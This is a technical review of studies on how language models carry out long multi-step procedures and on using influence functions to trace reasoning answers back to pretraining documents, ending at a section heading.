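A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step thus lets the model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions can hide large gains.

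Another experiment tested whether real models behave as the formula assumes. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "river" is −15, the correct replies are 40 and then 25. The model didn't have to plan, or to remember anything from training, although the prompt included a few solved examples.

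Sinha and colleagues first had seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, answer directly. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, whereas a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have about an even chance of reaching turn 69. Accuracy drops after the first turn partly because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number on the first turn and starts adding on the second.

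But accuracy also kept falling on later turns, so the researchers tested whether the cause was the length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, they rewrote the model's past replies so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, very large models (over 200 billion weights) were still nearly perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of wrong replies rose, accuracy fell for small and large models alike. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suspect that it comes from next-token prediction, since the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

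The errors are therefore not independent, but this matters less when a single mistake ruins the result, as in the repeated Tarn task. Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake in a run, because there is no earlier mistake to imitate, so such a task has already failed before self-conditioning begins. It does the most damage when a model could still recover, for instance by checking a total and correcting it.

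Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why. Deleting the history also helped the other models.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested, including the very large DeepSeek-V3, could handle more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. This is impressive for a 2025 model,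 but a model can add a list in any order and in batches, which it can't do with a procedure like repeated Tarn.

### Long procedures cut short

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used procedures in which the order does matter. Each one starts from two numbers and defines a series of new ones. For example, let S1 = 5 and S2 = 8. Then:

- S3 = S1 + S2, which is 13
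- S4 = S2 × S3, which is 104
- S5 = S4 / S2, which is 13
- S6 = S5 − S2, which is 5
- S7 = S2 × S6, which is 40

The model has to return 40. The researchers generated 55,000 of these problems, with 5 to 95 steps, and gave them to 15 openly available models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights. On average, the first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Accuracy fell by a further 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent ones.

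If all the models made mistakes independently and at the same constant rate, average accuracy would fall from 63% over 5 steps to 0.63¹⁹, or well under 1%, over 95 steps. The actual average at 95 steps is much higher because it mixes strong and weak models, and easy and hard procedures. Across all lengths, the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was right 60% of the time, and the worst, Mistral-7B, 1.5%.

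Many of the failures on long procedures involved missing steps or missing answers rather than wrong sums. Panda and colleagues counted the steps each model wrote down and found that models more often wrote too few as procedures got longer. For a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of replies with the right number of steps was 57 percentage points lower at 95 steps than at 5. Models also more often failed to give an answer in the required format. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, so missing answers could account for up to 25 points of the 43-point drop in accuracy.

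The prompt may have caused some of this. It required the model to show every intermediate step, but also required that the output "must contain only the tagged answer". A model that followed the second instruction would have appeared to skip the procedure, and gpt-oss-120b often answered almost immediately without writing out the steps. Some of the arithmetic was also unreasonably hard. In procedures made only of multiplications, the median answer was about 6 × 10³¹, and the largest had 191 digits. Models scored 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The study is therefore good evidence that these models become less reliable as procedures get longer, but the 20% figure probably understates how well they could follow 95 steps with a clearer prompt and smaller numbers. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

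### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about following a written procedure concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is a short recursive rule. To move *n* disks, the player first moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk to its destination, then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

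Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did well on small versions, but their accuracy dropped to near zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail at about 8 disks, which take at least 255 moves. The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to execute it. Performance did not improve, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. The same happened in Checker Jumping, where two groups of pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding into an empty space or jumping over a piece of the other colour.

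Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because finding a solution should take more work than following one. They concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical steps. The paper drew wide press coverage and several replies.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the test was at fault. Each move in a full list takes about 10 tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens would run out of space at 12 or 13 disks. Some models had also stopped early, writing that they did so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

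Length limits can't explain most of the failures, though. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed before 9 disks for most models, well short of the limit, and suggests that the models stopped sooner than they had to. Two later experiments suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and fed the resulting position back to it, so no single reply was long. It still began to fail at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models a budget of 30,000 tokens, which they never used up, and concluded that the token limit was not the main obstacle there.

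Lawsen's program test measures a different ability. Tower of Hanoi programs appear in many textbooks, so a model can write one from memory, and a correct program doesn't show whether the model could carry out the steps itself. Lawsen's finding that the models could state the procedure is therefore compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that they could not reliably execute it.

Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they failed, so they evidently had the algorithm already. This may be why supplying it in the prompt made no difference. The result is weak evidence about whether models can learn a *new* procedure from a description, and an invented puzzle would have been a better test. The lack of improvement on Checker Jumping is harder to dismiss because that puzzle is less famous.

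A constant error rate per move can produce a collapse this sharp, without any sudden loss of ability. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if errors are independent, the chance of success is roughly squared each time. At 99.5% accuracy per move, a model would solve 53% of puzzles with 7 disks, 28% with 8, 8% with 9 and fewer than 1% with 10.

A constant error rate per move does not fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but within 50 moves with 12. If every move had the same chance of error, the first 50 moves should go equally well in both puzzles. Models also wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles, although they were well below their output limit. Lawsen's suggestion that models cut long tasks short would fit the shorter reasoning, and perhaps the earlier mistake too, if a model that reasons less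 also makes mistakes sooner.

Lawsen's criticism of the River Crossing tests was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. The original study included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The original study's error undermines its conclusions about River Crossing but does not affect those about the Tower of Hanoi.

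### One step at a time

If long runs fail because errors accumulate, an obvious remedy is to ask for one step at a time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests this on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the solution strategy always in the prompt. In the strictest version, the model sees only the strategy and the current position, and returns one move and the resulting position. A separate program puts that position into a fresh copy of the prompt, so the model never sees its earlier mistakes and can't be misled by them.

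This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution, and better than letting the model do as many moves as it liked before restarting, though GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8% on every move. But in Checker Jumping, it made almost no mistakes on most moves and was wrong more than half the time on a few of them.

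That difference determines whether voting can help. Suppose a model answers each step nine times and the most common answer is used. If each answer has an 8% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.03% of steps. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 55% of the time on a particular step, the majority is wrong 62% of the time. Adding more votes raises that figure, so one such step can stop almost every run. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty seems to come more from the individual model than from the puzzle.

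The paper's own method, also called LEAD, gives the model back a little context. It first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the program counts votes for the disputed move until one option leads by three. Looking ahead can help the model detect a move that leads to a dead end. With this method, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with up to 13 pieces on each side (195 moves), whereas strict one-step prompting failed beyond 11 (143 moves).

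These results show that a model can follow a written strategy much further one step at a time than in a single reply. But the program around the model stores the position, controls when the model is asked for the next move, and runs the votes. Whether the model itself can carry out the procedure depends on which of these jobs it should have to do.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns any message into a 32-character code called a digest. MD5 keeps four large numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and mixes them with the message over 64 rounds. A change anywhere in the message scrambles the whole digest, so a model can't guess the answer or get it nearly right. The inputs included random strings, whose digests the model could not have memorised.

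The prompt contained short instructions, and exact software tools did the heavy arithmetic. The model had to call three tools in each round, plus two at the start and two at the end, for a total of 196 calls. Each call needed numbers from earlier ones. The model chose which tool to call, copied the right numbers into it and rearranged the four numbers after each round, so that the old *d* became the new *a*, the old *b* became the new *c*, and so on.

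Of the 34 runs that produced a digest, 21 (62%) were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call if errors are independent. This excludes 71 sessions that ended with no digest. Some of those were development runs that the researchers aborted, and many others broke down within the first 24 calls. Including all of them lowers the success rate to 20%. A fair figure lies somewhere between the two, and finding it would require a fixed set of runs planned in advance.

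The tools caused none of the errors in completed runs. The most common new mistake was in rearranging the four numbers, the one operation the model performed itself. Several failed runs also skipped rounds 40 to 47, much as the models in Panda and colleagues' study left out steps. Runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls if the software removed the model's earlier reasoning between calls.

In a second version, another copy of gpt-oss-120b replaced the arithmetic tools, answering each question three times and taking the majority answer. Pai and Xian report that the pair computed the digest without any exact tools, but they give no success count. Even if this version often works, it splits the procedure between one copy that keeps track of the steps and another that calculates. MD5 is also a published algorithm, so the model may have relied partly on its training. The first version is the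 clearest case here of a model controlling a long, exact procedure by itself, with tools doing the arithmetic.

### What a description is worth in examples

A user writing a prompt has to decide whether to include a description of the procedure, some examples or both. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) proposes comparing them using a description's *effective sample size*, the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by as much as the description does.

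To calculate it exactly, they use a simple statistical task. The task is a hidden list of *d* numbers, *w*. Each example gives a random list *x* and an output, which is the sum of each number in *x* times the matching number in *w*, plus random noise with variance 1. The description is a guess at *w* that is off by about τ for each number. Its *precision* is c = 1/τ², so a description that is typically off by 0.1 has a precision of 100.

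Suppose first that the description is certain to be about the right task, and that little is known about *w* without it. The expected squared error is then d/c with the description alone, and d/(t − d − 1) with *t* examples alone. These are equal when

t = c + d + 1.

With c = 100 and d = 5, the description is worth 106 examples. That is *d* + 1 more than the precision of 100, because the inputs are random and the examples therefore give more information about some of the hidden numbers than others.

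The value collapses if the description might be about something else. Let *p* be the probability that it is relevant, and let each hidden number have a variance of 10 when there is no description. The best possible predictor has to hedge, and its expected squared error is

d × [(1 − p²) × 10 + p² × τ²].

For d = 5, the error is 50 with no description and no examples. A precise description (τ = 0.1) reduces the error to 0.05 if the description is certainly relevant, but only to about 9.5 if there is a one-in-ten chance that it is irrelevant. In the second case, the description is equivalent to about 4.7 examples, and making it more precise hardly helps because almost all the remaining error comes from cases where it is irrelevant.

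Examples can rescue such a description, since they show whether it fits. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the value of three descriptions with a precision of 100, before the predictor has seen any examples and after it has seen 100:

| Description | Worth with no examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly relevant | 106 | 103 |
| One-in-ten chance of being irrelevant | 4.7 | 83.5 |
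| Certainly relevant, but covers only 3 of the 5 numbers | 3.2 | 44.0 |

Examples also make a partial description of a task more useful, because they fill in what it leaves out. It is therefore worth including examples with any instruction that might be wrong or out of date.

The figure of 4.7 should not be applied to procedures like Tarn. It depends on squared error, which gives very heavy weight to an occasional large miss, whereas answers about Tarn are either right or wrong. Someone who follows a definition that has a 90% chance of being correct can expect to be right about 90% of the time, and five examples would rarely do as well. The analysis also assumes a predictor that makes perfect use of the information it is given, and the studies above give plenty of reasons to doubt that models do.

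Nguyen and colleagues tested this last assumption on language models with an easier task than regression, estimating a mean from a few noisy numbers. The description might be that the mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. If the examples have a standard deviation of 60, the best estimate gives that description the weight of (60/10)² = 36 examples. With two examples that average 560, the estimate should be (36 × 510 + 2 × 560) / 38, or about 513.

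Without reasoning, all five models tested in that mode gave the description far too little weight. The description is worth 34.6 examples to an ideal predictor, but it was worth less than a third as many to each of the five models. With reasoning, four of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, had errors very close to the ideal predictor's. When the prompt gave the same description but stated a standard deviation of 30, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B relied on it less, and about as much as they should have, so they were not merely copying the number in the description.

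The researchers then added a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, which lowered the ideal value to 5.0. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched it when they reasoned, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached about two thirds of it. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 reached only about 1. Reasoning may help partly because it gives the model room to do the arithmetic. Even with reasoning, gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes in about 2% of its replies to prompts with a description. The prompts stated the precision and the risk as numbers, which real instructions almost never do.

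### A language from a grammar book

Translation provides a less clean comparison between descriptions and examples. The Kalamang language is almost absent from the web, so models can have learned very little of it in training. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built a test in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book. *Cartridges* (2025), a study of compact ways to store long prompts, used the same test and reports that the materials also include a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences.

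A grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples, and either could improve a model's translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock and colleagues compared prompts containing the whole book, only its translated examples, or everything except those examples. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples.

The pattern was less clear in individual sentences. In one about a family and a hundred coconut leaves, the model got the coconut leaves mostly right only when its prompt contained examples alone, but it then missed "one hundred", which it got right with the prompt that had no examples. It did worst with the full book. Extra explanations can evidently make the output worse, though a single sentence can't show how often.

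This need not contradict the idea that one description can replace many examples, because a chapter on Kalamang verbs is a very different kind of description from the code for Tarn. The code contains everything needed to get from any input to its output. A grammar omits much, is written for readers who know linguistic terms, and has to be combined with a vocabulary before anyone can use it to produce a sentence. It is closer to the partial description in the table above, which is of little use by itself.

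That comparison is imperfect, because a partial description should become more useful once examples are available, and the grammar's explanations added almost nothing to them. Perhaps the sentences already showed most of what was in the explanations, or perhaps the models couldn't apply the explanations. The study appeared in September 2024, when reasoning models were just arriving, and the later results on estimating a mean suggest that models use a description much better when they reason first. Repeating the Kalamang test with reasoning models could show which of these possibilities is right.

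## Tracing answers back to the documents a model was trained on

Researchers know exactly what a model had to work from when a definition is in the prompt, but not when the model learned a procedure in pretraining. A model that can calculate a slope may have learned the method from a textbook formula, a function in a code library, thousands of solved exercises, or all of these. In principle, researchers could measure what one document contributed by training the model again without it and seeing what changes. But one training run of a large model can cost millions of dollars, and the test would need a new run for every document. Researchers therefore estimate the result with *influence functions*, a technique that came from statistics in the 1970s and was brought to deep learning in 2017.

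### From retraining to a formula

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the total loss J, the sum of the losses L on the individual documents. If one document counts slightly more in that sum, the best weights shift slightly. An influence function gives the rate of that shift.

At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero, which means that no small change to the weights would lower the loss. Increasing a document's weight in the sum by ε adds ε∇L to the gradient, where ∇L is the gradient of that document's loss. The weights then have to move until the total gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the *Hessian*, H, a table of numbers that records how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the gradient by about HΔ, so HΔ + ε∇L = 0, and

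Δ = −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L.

A researcher usually cares less about the weights than about something the model does, such as the log-probability it gives to a particular answer. Call that quantity f. A small move Δ changes f by about ∇f · Δ, so the influence of the document on f, for each unit of added weight, is

−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L.

Removing the document means setting ε to −1, which reverses the sign. Every term in the formula comes from the current model, so no retraining is necessary.

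### A case with one weight

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight, such as the line y = wx. We can fit this line to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 9), with a loss of ½(y − wx)² for each point. The best w is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 37/14 ≈ 2.64. Without the third point, it is 10/5 = 2, so removing that point changes w by −0.64.

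H is the sum of the squared x values, 14. At x = 3 the line predicts 7.93, which is 1.07 too low, so the gradient of the third point's loss is −3 × 1.07 = −3.21. The formula then estimates a change in slope of −3.21/14, or −0.23. This estimate has the right sign but is little more than a third of the true change. If f is the line's prediction at x = 4, the estimated fall is 0.92 and the true fall is 2.57.

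The estimate is off because it uses the full curvature, H = 14, which includes 9 from the third point. Removing that point leaves a curvature of 5, so the same gradient moves w by 3.21/5 = 0.64. In this simple problem, the true change is always the estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the removed point's share of the full curvature, here 9/14.

This correction is negligible if one document among millions contributes a millionth of the curvature, so the failure with three points is no reason to reject the method for large models. That doesn't show the method works for them, because a document's share of the curvature can be much larger than average for some combinations of weights. If only one page in the training data defines Tarn, that page may contribute most of the curvature for the combination that stores the definition.

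Estimates for single documents can also be misleading about groups of documents. Suppose the data include (3, 9) twice. The best w is now 64/23 ≈ 2.78. Removing one copy lowers it by only 0.14 because the other copy is still there, while removing both lowers it by 0.78, more than five times as much. Many web pages explain how to calculate a slope, so each could have a tiny influence even if the model could not have learned the method if all of them were removed.

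### Scaling up to a language model

Unlike a line fitted by least squares, which has one best w, a neural network has many sets of weights that fit about equally well, and developers stop training before it settles on any of them. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) accept that influence functions are therefore a poor match for retraining. Influence functions instead approximate an adjustment to the finished model, called the *proximal Bregman response function*. The weights shift to take account of the extra document, while penalties keep the weights, and the outputs on other data, close to what they were.

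Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits, which are parts of a network that work together to carry out a computation. A general ability to subtract or divide may well be such a circuit. If certain documents led the model to form it early in training, a small adjustment to the finished model might not reveal them.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute, because it has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It starts from a version of the Hessian that never has negative curvature, adds a small constant so that the inverse exists, and treats the layers as independent.

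Within each layer, EK-FAC builds the curvature from two much smaller tables, one of how the layer's inputs vary together and one of how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature table would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 32 million in total. Inverting the small tables is enough to invert their combination. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps the directions defined by these tables but remeasures the curvature along each one, which makes the approximation more accurate.

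Grosse and colleagues checked the EK-FAC estimates on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. The estimates matched the proximal Bregman response better than a plain comparison of gradients did, and about as well as a far slower, older method. They did not compare the estimates with the results of retraining, which would have taken too much compute. They applied EK-FAC only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

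### Matching words and matching methods

Grosse and colleagues then applied the method to four models, the largest with 52 billion weights, and searched at least 10 million passages of training text for most of their experiments. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. None of the eight questions for which they plotted the scores had a passage above 1, so the models seem to have learned these answers from many passages rather than by memorising a handful. Still, for the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question.

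The kind of passage that ranked highest changed with model size. One question was a school math problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, one of the top passages came from a lawsuit over a lift accident that involved metal clips. For the largest, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem, and the next counted friendships among four girls.

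A test with code showed the same change. The researchers gave the models part of a binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list, with single letters in place of the variable names. The small model's top passage repeated the letters A, B and C. One of the large model's top passages was a binary search in Java with ordinary variable names. That passage ranked third after the researchers filtered out suspicious results. They chose it because it was interesting, so it shows that such matches can occur but not how often.

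Word order mattered more than expected. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the same is true of procedures, a page that gives a rule and only afterwards mentions the name Tarn would do little to help a model recall the rule from the name.

### Forty facts and forty calculations

Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare how models recall facts with how they carry out procedures. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, both pretrained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents from that data by taking six at random from every training batch. Each document was 512 tokens long, making about 2.5 billion tokens in all.

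Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions. The 7B model's reasoning questions were 20 two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 that asked for the slope of the line through two points. The 35B model was given the same slope questions and 20 linear equations to solve. The researchers measured each document's influence on the log-probability of the model's whole answer, including its chain of thought. They divided each score by −log p, where p is the answer's probability, so that long and short answers could be compared.

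If a model uses one method for every slope question, a document that helps with one such question should help with the others. Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between pairs of questions' influence scores across all 5 million documents. For the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. Some pairs of reasoning questions reached about 0.95, so the documents affected both answers in nearly the same way.

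Two slope questions also look alike on the page, which might be enough to produce a correlation. To test this, the researchers wrote control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" For the 7B model, the correlation between this particular question and the real slope questions averaged only 0.05. But some control questions correlated with each other at up to 0.38, so shared wording can have a considerable effect. For each task, the researchers then found the highest correlation with any question that needed no reasoning, and counted how many of the 190 pairs within the task exceeded it:

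| Task | Model | Pairs above that level, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the correlations for linear equations come mainly from superficial similarities. They connect this with the 35B model's weaker ability at the task, which it could do reliably only when x was positive. The evidence of a shared method is good for slopes, moderate for arithmetic and poor for linear equations.

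The models also relied less on individual documents when reasoning. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, the top documents usually had less total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question. This would make sense if models learn facts from a few specific documents and methods from many interchangeable ones.

In one contrary result, for the 35B model, the highest-ranked documents held a larger share of the positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. The researchers suggest this may be because models need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also suspect noise. For the slope question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was an apparently unrelated page about a lunar eclipse over Kiribati in 1946.

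### Looking for the answers

A model that retrieved its answers should depend heavily on documents that contain them. For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger model, and checked the results by hand. For a calculation, they also counted the answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

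| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35B | 30% | 0% |

(The 7.4% represents two questions, so it must be a share of about 27 questions and not of all 40.)

This contrast is informative only if the sample contained answers to the reasoning questions. The researchers searched a random part of it further and, in documents outside the top 500, found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions and one complete answer. That answer was split between two documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million, so the model had evidently not relied on them. For slopes and linear equations, they found only three steps, and they found no complete answer to any of the 35B model's reasoning questions. The 35B model's score of zero is therefore weak evidence against retrieval, because the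 sample may have contained nothing to retrieve, and the argument depends mostly on the 7B model's arithmetic.

Descriptions of the method did appear among the influential documents. For slopes, the researchers found formulae or code for the calculation in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. These came from only about 20 distinct documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations. The same documents ranked highly for question after question, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence given that there were 5 million documents.

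The researchers also compared the sources of the influential documents. Among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions, pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a large section on programming, were 50 times as common as in the training data for the 7B model and 62 times as common for the 35B model. Documents from other code sources were about twice as common as expected, even among the top 50,000. For factual questions, Wikipedia and a collection of mathematics and trivia stood out.

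Code was just as overrepresented among the documents that made the answers *less* likely as among those that made them more likely. It was also overrepresented for the reasoning control questions, which required no calculation. These findings make it harder to conclude that code teaches models to reason. Perhaps code affects how a model lays out any step-by-step answer. Ruis and colleagues leave open why code matters, and experiments that change the amount of code in pretraining can test its effect more directly.

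### Descriptions or worked examples?

The paper's central claim is that the models answer these questions using something like a general strategy rather than retrieval, drawing on documents that carry out or describe similar reasoning. The evidence supports this reasonably well for slopes and arithmetic. It doesn't show that the models learned any procedure from a description, because the influential documents include many worked examples.

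One of these was a worksheet of solved problems on the order of operations. It ranked second for the question (5 − 3) × 12 and contains the step 5 − 3 = 2. But it also ranked in the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and it probably doesn't contain most of their answers. The 7B model seems to have learned a method from the worksheet's worked examples.

Ruis and colleagues had a larger model label how each of the top 500 documents related to its question. With 20 slope questions, that makes 10,000 pairs of a question and a document for each model. These are some of the counts for the 7B model's slope questions:

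| Label | Count |
|---|---|
| Similar arithmetic on similar numbers | 7,312 |
| Explains in words how to calculate the slope between two points | 2,959 |
| Mathematics that calculates the slope between two points | 2,490 |
| Code that calculates the slope between two points | 1,633 |

A document could have several labels, and the labelling was rough. The label "other types of maths" appears 10,787 times, which is more than the number of pairs, and the researchers discarded a label for step-by-step reasoning because the labelling model applied it to almost everything. Still, documents containing similar arithmetic clearly made up a large part of the influential material. Some of the mathematics in the third row may also have been calculations for particular points rather than the general formula.

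Even the pure descriptions could be influential either because they help the model state the rule or because they help it apply the rule. Many of the models' answers begin with the rule itself, "Slope = (change in y) / (change in x)". The influence score covers the whole answer, so a document that contains the formula can score highly by making the model more likely to write it, whether or not the document helps with the calculation. In the terms used for Tarn, the document may have lowered the declarative loss and left the execution loss unchanged. The model could then have learned subtraction and division from other documents, and followed the formula as if a user had supplied it.

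The examples Ruis and colleagues give fit this explanation. The influence scores for two slope questions whose answers differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. For another pair, which had the same final answer but different line breaks, the correlation was 0.55. The researchers remark that the numbers seem to contribute little to the correlations. A useful follow-up would measure influence only on the tokens where the model states the result of a calculation. If the formula documents still ranked highly there, that would be much stronger evidence that they helped the model execute the procedure.

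The control questions can't settle this, because most of their answers don't follow the layout of a full solution. They do show that mentioning slopes is not enough to produce a high correlation. A stricter control would keep the layout and change the procedure, for example by asking for an invented quantity that adds the coordinates where the slope formula subtracts them.

### What the method leaves out

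The sample would be only one token in a thousand of the pretraining data for a model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that this allows the opposite conclusion, because the models might depend on a few rare documents that contain the answers, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

They give several reasons for thinking this unlikely. The influential documents they found are plainly relevant, the correlations within a task are strong, and the control questions don't produce the same pattern. They also doubt that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. That argument is persuasive for (5 − 3) × 12, because pages containing 5 − 3 = 2 are common, but less so for the slope through (41, 23) and (18, 92). For the slope problem, the strongest evidence is that the same few formula and code documents kept reappearing, which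 retrieval of separate answers would not explain.

The study also ignores fine-tuning, although the models that wrote the answers had gone through it. Ruis and colleagues defend this by citing earlier work, which found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. That may be true of the ability to calculate a slope, but fine-tuning could easily have taught the models how to lay out their solutions, and layout accounts for part of the correlations.

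Attention layers are also missing, and general-purpose operations may depend on them. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on "procedural data", by which they mean sequences generated by simple rules, not descriptions of the rules. Examples include nested brackets and a list followed by its copy. They then moved parts of each trained model into a new model, which they fine-tuned on another task.

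After a model was trained on copying, transferring all its weights gave 18.8% accuracy on a task that required finding an item in a long sequence, while transferring only the attention layers gave 99.0%. But for additions written with the digits reversed, transferring the MLP layers helped more than transferring the attention layers. Most of these models had two layers, so the results can't show where Command R stores anything. They make it plausible, however, that part of a procedure lies outside the weights that Ruis and colleagues examined, as those researchers suggest when they discuss why the numbers matter so little.

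Finally, influence functions measure how training documents affect the probability of a text, not whether the text is correct. In one printed answer, the 7B model calculates a slope as 19/−19, writes that it will multiply by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", and still ends with −1. The result is correct, but the multiplication step makes no sense. The influence scores for this answer still rank documents partly by how much more likely they made the model to write that step.

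Ruis and colleagues tested whether removing highly ranked examples and retraining lowers accuracy, though only with fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion weights on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which involve addition, subtraction or counting. Then they removed 2,000 questions and fine-tuned the original model again, repeating this five times for each method of choosing the questions. Average accuracy was 57% after removing questions at random, 43% after removing those ranked highest by a simpler gradient method, and 38% after removing those ranked highest by EK-FAC. On a multiple-choice test, removing 2,500 of 10,000 examples with the same three methods gave 81%, 79% and 74%, respectively.

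High-ranking examples therefore affect accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. Pretraining is much longer, and its data are far more varied and repetitive. The direct test would have been to remove the slope documents from pretraining and see whether the models could still calculate slopes. The researchers did not do this, and they describe even a smaller version, on part of the pretraining data, as extremely expensive.

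### Later tests of the method

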